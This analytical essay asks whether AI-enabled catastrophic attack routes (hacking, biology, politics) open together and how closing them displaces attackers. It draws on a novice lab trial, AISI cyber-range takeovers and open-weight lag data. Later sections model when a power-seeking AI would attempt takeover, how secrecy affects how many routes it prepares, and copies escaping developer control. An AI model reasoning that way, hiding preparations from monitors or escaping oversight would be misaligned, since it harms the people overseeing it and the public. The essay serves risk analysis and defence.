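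The fall might also have happened because the best systems were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks by late 2024. When scores bunch at the top, the small differences that remain are partly luck, so correlations drop even if the underlying ability is as general as ever. Zhu's more recent data still show one dominant factor, so any decline after 2024 was limited.

### One ability, or many that developers improve together

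Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the system better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. They rise together only because customers want systems that can do everything and developers can afford to build them.

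AI has at times resembled both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Later, systems trained only to predict the next word of text overtook programs designed for particular language tasks. Epoch AI sees the second dimension in its data as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its systems were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

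Benchmark scores would be much the same in both worlds, but the routes to catastrophe might differ. In a deep world, a company that trained a model only to program better would also make it better at advising on biology. In a contingent world, the model would improve at biology only if somebody paid for that training, and knowledge that few customers want could lag years behind. The routes might still open at about the same time in a contingent world if developers kept improving everything at once. But their common cause would then be the market for AI, and they would not depend on one capability in the sense that step (2) describes.

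### What a correlation can't show

Even if AI systems' scores on two tests are perfectly correlated, a system able to take one attack route might still be unable to take the other. Suppose five systems score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a test of hacking, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a test of laboratory skill. The rank correlation is 1 because both tests put the systems in the same order. If a cyberattack requires a score of at least 40 on the hacking test, and a biological attack requires at least 40 on the laboratory test, two of the systems can take the cyber route and none can take the biological one.

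The correlation can also be about zero when every system can take both routes. This happens if all five systems score above 90 on both tests and their ranking on one test is unrelated to their ranking on the other.

It would therefore be a mistake to use a figure like 75 percent as q, the chance in the shared-capability model that a route works once the capability exists. A correlation depends on how systems differ from one another, while q depends on how the best systems compare with what the route requires. Most benchmarks also consist of questions or computer tasks, so they don't test whether a system can buy materials, keep cells alive or persuade a guard to open a door. High scores are good evidence that a system knows what to do, which is one part of a route. Evidence about the rest has to come from watching people or AI systems attempt something closer to the real task.

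### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence of this kind for biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random 77 could use the internet and the leading AI systems of the time, with the systems' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

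By then, leading AI systems were outscoring experts on written biology tests. In the laboratory, they made little difference to how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it.

The AI systems did appear to help with some of the work. Of the people who had them, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though anything from 0.74 to 2.62 times was plausible. The trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting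 a doubling of the odds, because so few people finished the central tasks. It is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

People seem to have been held back partly by a lack of hands-on skill, which written tests don't measure. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system, perhaps because it is easier to learn sterile technique by watching someone than by reading instructions. The AI systems also often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a novice could not catch these mistakes. People who used the systems more did no better at growing cells.

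The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as the internet alone did. This is compatible with the trial if AI makes planning much easier but carrying out the plan only slightly easier. AISI also reported that novices with access to AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which is harder to reconcile with the trial. But some novices in the trial succeeded too, including several who had no AI, so the important figure is how many more succeed because of AI.

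The trial is weak evidence of how an AI system acting on its own would fare. Such a system might hire trained people, who would be better than novices at spotting its mistakes. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack, because it supplied the laboratory and the materials. It also used older AI systems than those of 2026, which may well give better help. No comparable trial with the newer systems seems to be public.

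### Simulated attacks on computer networks

An attack through computers avoids most of these physical requirements, and AI systems have quickly improved at simulated attacks. AISI builds *cyber ranges*, imitation company networks that an AI system tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first system to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version in May. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) in December.

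| Reported in 2026 | Range | AI system | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
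| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and leave out one run that a technical fault cut short. Zero Energy has much stronger defences than the earlier ranges, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

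These are still simulations, and AISI had switched off the systems' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other reasons for caution. Nobody was monitoring the network and responding to the intrusion, the goal was narrow, and the network was small and had no real users. A configuration error also let the systems start from a better position than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

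Epoch AI reports that some sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks and that its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This shows that a high score does not by itself mean disaster. But the released system had safeguards, and a few uneventful months can't rule out an attack that is rare or takes longer to prepare. The cyber ranges also test only part of the cyber route, because breaking into one company falls far short of disabling the networks a country depends on.

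GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, whereas GPT-6 Astra always did. The shared-capability model holds q fixed, so it cannot account for such a jump between two systems from the same company. It may be more realistic to give each route its own threshold, in which case the important question is how far apart the thresholds are.

### Whether the routes open together

The evidence on the two routes comes from different dates, so it doesn't quite support the conclusion that the cyber route is opening while the biological one stays mostly shut. When the trial ended in August 2025, nobody had yet seen an AI system complete any of these ranges. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released the following month, could complete, with 80 percent reliability, cyber tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes. That estimate is on the low side because AISI limited how much computing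 the system could use. Even so, AI systems were not yet capable of a long attack by either route in the summer of 2025.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next systems beat that trend. There is no second biology trial to compare with the first. If AI's help with laboratory work improved as quickly, AI could reach the cyber and biological thresholds at about the same time. But if manual skill and materials are the main obstacles, the biological route could lag for years while scores on written biology tests keep rising.

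In April, Mythos Preview could complete the range The Last Ones but not Cooling Tower, a range that imitates a network controlling industrial equipment. By May, a newer version had completed both. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower, not on the industrial equipment. Better general hacking skill was therefore probably enough to get past the obstacle, as step (2) would predict for routes that run entirely through computers.

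So step (2) looks fairly strong among routes that use similar skills on similar machines, but much weaker between those routes and ones that need a laboratory. The available tests provide little evidence about the political route. A cluster of routes may therefore open at almost the same time, while a few others open later or not at all.

Suppose a capable system appears in 20 percent of futures. In those futures, two computer routes each work 90 percent of the time and a laboratory route works 10 percent of the time, independently of one another. The total risk is 19.8 percent. Closing the laboratory route lowers the total by 0.02 percentage points, and closing one computer route lowers it by 1.6. Closing both computer routes lowers it by 17.8, because only the laboratory route is left, and it rarely works.

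## Closing AI attack routes one at a time or together

Two computer routes can replace each other only if an attacker can switch between them in time and without much difficulty. The proponents assume in step (3) of their argument that attackers can do this. That could be true of an AI system acting on its own but false of people who misuse AI, or the reverse.

An attacker who loses access to one developer's AI system can turn to another's, and one who makes no progress on a biological attack can try hacking instead.

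### Moving to another AI system

The easiest replacement is often an *open-weight* system. Its developer has published the weights, the numbers the system learned in training, so anyone can download it, alter it and run it privately. People can use a closed system only through its developer, who can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the system. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. Users can also often undo an open-weight system's training to refuse harmful requests.

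Attackers who switch to an open-weight system usually have to accept a less capable one. Researchers measure the gap by how long ago the best closed systems performed as well as the best open-weight ones do now. The table combines AISI's results with two findings listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and with CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI is AISI's American counterpart, and Z.ai is a Chinese company whose GLM systems were among the most capable open-weight ones that year.

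| Source | Published in 2026 | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Simulated attacks on networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | July | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Cyber capability | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

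It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so its July result suggests open-weight systems were catching up. But Epoch AI's October figure for cyber is no lower than AISI's, and Epoch's estimate of the lag in general capability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In CAISI's test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available credit and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57 percent, even though AISI had tested Mythos Preview two months before GLM-5.2 came out. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A preliminary assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese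 company Moonshot AI, performed significantly worse than the newest closed systems on cyber tests.

Switching models can save an attacker money. One long run in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

AISI describes the lag before open-weight systems catch up as time for defenders to prepare. Suppose a developer blocks 100 attacks by users of its newest system, and 80 of the attackers wait six months for an equally capable open-weight system before trying again. If the later attacks do as much harm as the blocked ones would have, blocking prevents only 20 percent of the harm it first appeared to prevent. If defenders use the six months to halve the harm each attack can do, blocking prevents 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent.

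### What developers see after a ban

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a report on misusers the company caught, describes a growing number of groups that appeared to use several AI models. One was an influence operation, probably Russian, that had resumed after an earlier disruption. It used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other models that generate video. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups may use different models at different points in their work.

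A group that uses several models may be using them as complements rather than substitutes. If it writes its prompts with one model and makes its videos with another, blocking the first could make the second less useful. Still, a group that already works with several models should find it easier to replace one. Some groups persist after a disruption, as the Russian operation did, but that operation went back to the same company's system.

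No developer can calculate a displacement rate from its own records. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or another company's to avoid being watched. The data is therefore most likely to miss the attackers who are most likely to switch.

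### Moving to another field

An attacker who switches from hacking to biology, for example, needs a motive as well as the skills. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes cyber operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals who wanted money and individuals with political aims. An extortionist or a spy would gain little from an epidemic, just as kidnapping a diplomat was no use to the hijackers who wanted to reach Cuba.

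OpenAI found that the groups it disrupted were using AI to speed up their old methods and had gained no new offensive abilities from its models. This suggests that most people who misuse AI stay in a field they know, although OpenAI was not studying whether they switch.

AI may make hacking easier to take up. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. Laboratory work seems harder to take up, since novices with AI did no better than others at the central tasks in the biology trial. If so, more attackers would move from biology to hacking than the other way round, and switching would undo more of the benefit of closing a route in biology than of closing a similar one in computing.

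Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible has a motive to try any attack route. As with ordinary crime, the behavior of most offenders is poor evidence of what such a determined minority would do.

### When an AI would attack at all

An AI system that sought power would not be tied to one field by habit or training in the way a person is. But it would also have to decide whether attacking was worthwhile. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks this decision into five parts:

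- how much the AI values the best option that doesn't involve taking over
- how much it would value the world it controlled after a takeover
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely the attempt is to succeed
- how bad a failed attempt would be for it

Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments for AI catastrophe, such as those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, can skip most of this because they assume that the AI could take over very easily and by a very wide variety of paths. If success is almost certain, the AI has no reason to fear failure, and even a slight preference for control is enough for it to act. If there are many paths, an inhibition against lying or killing won't stop the AI, because it can find a path that the inhibition doesn't cover, just as it can find a way around a closed route.

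If takeover is harder, the AI has to weigh attempting it against not attempting it. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 percent sure that it exists. If a takeover has even a 1 percent chance of failing and getting the paperclip destroyed, attempting one lowers the AI's chance of ending up with a paperclip to 99 percent at best, so the AI does better not to try.

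For an AI with a single attempt, Carlsmith's factors can be put into a simple formula. The AI attacks only if its chance of success is higher than

(value of the peaceful option − value of failure) ÷ (value of success − value of failure)

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI and failure is worth nothing, and that three routes have success chances of 90, 85 and 60 percent. The effect of closing them depends on what the peaceful option is worth:

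| Routes closed | Risk if the peaceful option is worth 80 | Risk if it is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| The best | 85% | 85% |
| The best two | 0% | 60% |

Closing one route lowers the risk by 5 points either way. Closing a second eliminates the risk from the AI that values peace at 80, because its last route is not worth trying, but the AI that values peace at 20 switches to that route.

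Inhibitions could have a similar effect. Suppose developers have trained an AI to object strongly to deceiving people, and only one of its routes involves no deception. Closing that route may be enough to stop it, even though the deceptive ones would work. Carlsmith thinks fairly imprecise training could be enough in some cases if the AI has few routes to choose from. This depends on training producing a real objection to deception, which an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals would not have.

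One reader of Carlsmith's analysis argued that AI systems would usually do better by gaining wealth and influence lawfully, because war is wasteful and other AIs might fight back. Another replied that this does little to reassure people who worry about losing control even peacefully.

Carlsmith accepts that his argument may not apply to extremely powerful systems, which could still take over easily. He thinks the incentives of weaker systems matter too, because those systems will come first and could help people make the later ones safe. Step (3) could therefore fail for the first dangerous systems but hold for later ones.

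### Why an AI might switch more than people, or less

A capable AI that had decided to attack would have several advantages over people in switching routes. Hackers who turned to biology would have to recruit a biologist, whereas a general system might already have the knowledge. It could also plan a new attack faster. Copies of it could work on several routes at once, so it might not need to choose between them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make a related point in *Misalignment or misuse?*, that an AI with a better way to achieve its goal than seeking power may still seek power as well if it can do enough things at once.

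The need for secrecy works against having several plans. Suppose each route has an independent 50 percent chance of working, and preparing a route carries some chance that people will notice and shut the AI down before it acts. If it isn't caught, it can try every route it has prepared. Its overall chance of success is then:

| Routes prepared | If each carries a 10% risk of discovery | If each carries a 40% risk of discovery |
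|---|---|---|
| One | 45% | 30% |
| Two | 61% | 27% |
| Three | 64% | 19% |

When discovery is unlikely, the AI does best to prepare all three routes, so closing one achieves little. When discovery is likely, it does best to prepare only one. If a defender closes that route without the AI noticing, the AI has no alternative ready, but if the AI knows about the closure in advance, it can prepare a different route. Better monitoring can therefore make closing a route more valuable, even if the monitoring uncovers no plots.

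An AI could also lose more from a failed attempt than a human group would. When police arrest one terrorist, the others can carry on. If people discover that one copy of an AI has attacked them, they have reason to shut down or retrain every copy, since all of them probably have the same goals. An AI that had already put copies beyond its developer's reach would have less to lose.

### Which switches a measure prevents

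In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) looks for measures specific to one route and for measures that apply to many. Mapping the steps of a particular scenario shows where it could be interrupted. Sorting risks by general features, such as whether the harm is intentional, suggests broader measures like checking customers' identities and securing AI models against theft.

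A measure can prevent a switch to another AI system, a switch to another field, both or neither:

| Measure | Does it stop a move to another AI system? | Does it stop a move to another field? | Main benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Yes, where suppliers screen | No | Some delay for legitimate laboratories |
| Filtering dangerous biology out of training data | Only if every capable developer does it | No | Help with some medical research |
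| Restricting cyber features | Only until open-weight systems catch up | No | Help for defenders who lack access |
| Securing model weights | It stops moves to stolen copies | Yes, for would-be users of those copies | Little, apart from the expense |
| Limiting access to capable systems | Only if every capable developer does it | Yes | Cheap, private and adaptable AI |
| Slowing development | Only if competitors slow down too | Yes | Earlier cures and economic growth |

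In DNA screening, companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Unlike the other two single-route measures, this screening works the same way whichever AI system helped the customer, and it would also obstruct an AI that placed an order itself. It can't stop a customer from using a supplier that doesn't screen, and it has no effect on the cyber or political routes.

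Filtering training data closes part of the biological route inside the AI system. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from a training dataset, then trained language models on it from scratch. The models strongly resisted later attempts to teach them this material and showed no decline in unrelated abilities. This makes filtering one of the few safeguards that can still work after a model's weights are published. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it. They were also much smaller than the leading systems, which may be able to work out more of what the filter removed.

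Filtering training data works against people who switch models only if nobody releases an equally capable unfiltered model. If five developers release comparable open-weight systems and each has an independent 80 percent chance of filtering its data, the chance that all five filter is about a third. Safeguards already vary widely. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American systems did, and in more detail, although CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

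A developer that restricts cyber features gives its system's strongest hacking abilities only to approved users, such as security teams. These users can then find and repair flaws before open-weight systems catch up. Other defenders go without this help, and some of them may need it urgently. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

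### Measures on what the routes share

Securing a model's weights prevents thieves from running a copy without safeguards and using it for any attack they choose. It also makes it harder for an AI to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that even organisations that invest heavily in security, such as the American National Security Agency, have had severe breaches. Securing the weights deprives the public of little compared with withholding the system, because legitimate users can still use it through the developer.

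Competitors can acquire some of a system's abilities without stealing its weights by training their own system on its answers, which is called *distillation*. Anthropic argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that systems produced this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. According to the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic has alleged that accounts linked to the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude between May and July 2026. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, so its account needs independent confirmation. If Anthropic is right, limits on who may use a closed system can fail even when no one steals its weights.

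Limiting access to capable AI would affect every attack route that relies on it, but also many harmless uses. AISI notes that people can run open-weight systems without sending data to a developer, adapt them to special tasks, and rely on them not to change or disappear. It adds that researchers can study their internal workings to make AI safer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also say that keeping powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power, which is itself a risk factor for catastrophic misuse. A limit meant to close several routes could therefore make the political route easier for those who still have access.

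Slower development acts on the capability itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race to build AI that matches the best people at every kind of mental work would increase five catastrophic risks at once:

- takeover by a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend
- deliberate misuse of an obedient AI
- war to stop a rival from building such an AI
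- a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse
- a gradual transfer of power to AI

They write that the five rest on substantively different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. But the first three seem more closely connected. A takeover requires an AI that can overpower everyone else, their version of misuse requires much the same, and the war would start because governments believed that AI could provide this power. Showing that AI won't provide such an overwhelming advantage would weaken all three but mostly not affect the last two.

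Slowing down has costs even for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but also present the case for it. Advanced AI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and safety researchers may need more capable systems to study or to help with their work. A developer that slows down alone may also lose its lead to a competitor, which is another kind of displacement. The world gains a year if the competitor is equally careful and reaches the same capability a year later than the developer would have, but it may end up worse off if the competitor is less careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore recommend international cooperation.

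### When preventing misalignment helps misusers

A measure can also increase one risk while reducing another. *Alignment* is the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many alignment methods reduce the risk of an AI takeover but make catastrophic misuse easier. A more obedient system is more useful to a would-be dictator because it is more likely to carry out a long plan as instructed.

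Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10 percent and the chance of catastrophic misuse is 5 percent, and that the two can't both happen. The total risk is 15 percent. An alignment method that lowers the takeover risk to 4 percent but raises the misuse risk to 8 percent lowers the total to 12 percent. The method still helps, but only half as much as the drop in takeover risk suggests. The added misuse risk comes from the method itself, not from anyone switching routes.

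Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine two kinds of method. In *learning from feedback*, developers train a system on ratings of its answers, usually to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make the system more useful to people with bad aims. Harmlessness training is meant to counter this, but anyone who can retrain the system can undo it cheaply. *Representation engineering* changes a system's behaviour by altering its internal activity, and can make it less honest as easily as more honest. For now, only developers and people with a copy of the weights can use it.

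A developer could in principle avoid the trade-off by aligning a system with the interests of everyone it might affect, so that it wouldn't serve one group against the rest. But anyone who can retrain the system could redirect it to serve a smaller group. A very capable system might also on its own resist misuse, though the same resistance could prevent its makers from correcting a mistake.

A system might also be aligned well enough to avoid a takeover but too unreliable to carry out a long malicious plan. Its goals might match its operators' goals at first but not change with them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that such a system could drift into misalignment, and that partial alignment might combine the dangers of takeover and malicious use.

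Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see more promise in research that makes a system's behaviour stable when people try to manipulate it, because this doesn't aim to give anyone more control over the system's goals. They also favour social measures such as independent risk assessments, legal liability for harm, identity checks on customers and less competition over speed. These could reduce both risks, or at least one without increasing the other. They call their conclusions speculative and don't estimate how large the trade-off is.

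### Hardening many targets at once

Defenders can also make the world harder to attack without changing AI systems. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued for this in his response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its two endings, an AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same. He thought a world with such advanced technology could also clean its indoor air, detect infections early, write far more secure software and give people AI assistants that help them resist manipulation.

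Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model lacks. A persuasive email, for example, might be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud. They would therefore put most defences where attacks arrive, such as in email filters. They also think that trying to keep AI in a few hands creates single points of failure.

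This approach doesn't depend on every developer cooperating, and it works whether the attacker is a person or an AI. Much of it would be useful even without an attack. Cleaner air, for example, also prevents ordinary infections. Closing later routes can be worth far more than closing earlier ones, so a programme that covers many fields may succeed even if stopping after the first would achieve almost nothing.

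One objection is that attackers adapt faster than defenders. Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out in The Next Web's article that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Both can be right, because a good defence is easy to copy but many organisations are slow to install it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. In such cases, defenders have to deliver fixes faster as well as find more flaws.

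A second objection is that the defenders' own AI systems may be untrustworthy. If the systems that write secure software or watch for new diseases share the attacker's goals, they could sabotage several defences at once. Buterin's proposal therefore works better if the defenders' systems come from different developers and people can check their work by other means.

The most serious objection is that a sufficiently capable AI would overcome any defence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that society could do little to constrain an AI that was powerful enough to disempower humanity and wanted to. Their conclusion follows from assuming the AI is that powerful, so it gives little reason to think the same of weaker systems.

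Modestly hardening every route could be enough to deter a weaker AI. In the earlier example, the AI with a peaceful option worth 80 would attack only if its chance of success was above 80 percent. Closing its best route lowered the risk from 90 percent to 85. If defenders instead made every route 15 percent less likely to work, the success chances would fall to 76.5, about 72 and 51 percent, and the AI wouldn't attack. An AI with a peaceful option worth only 20 would still attack, with a 76.5 percent chance of success. To deter it, defenders would have to lower every route's chance of success to 20 percent or less.
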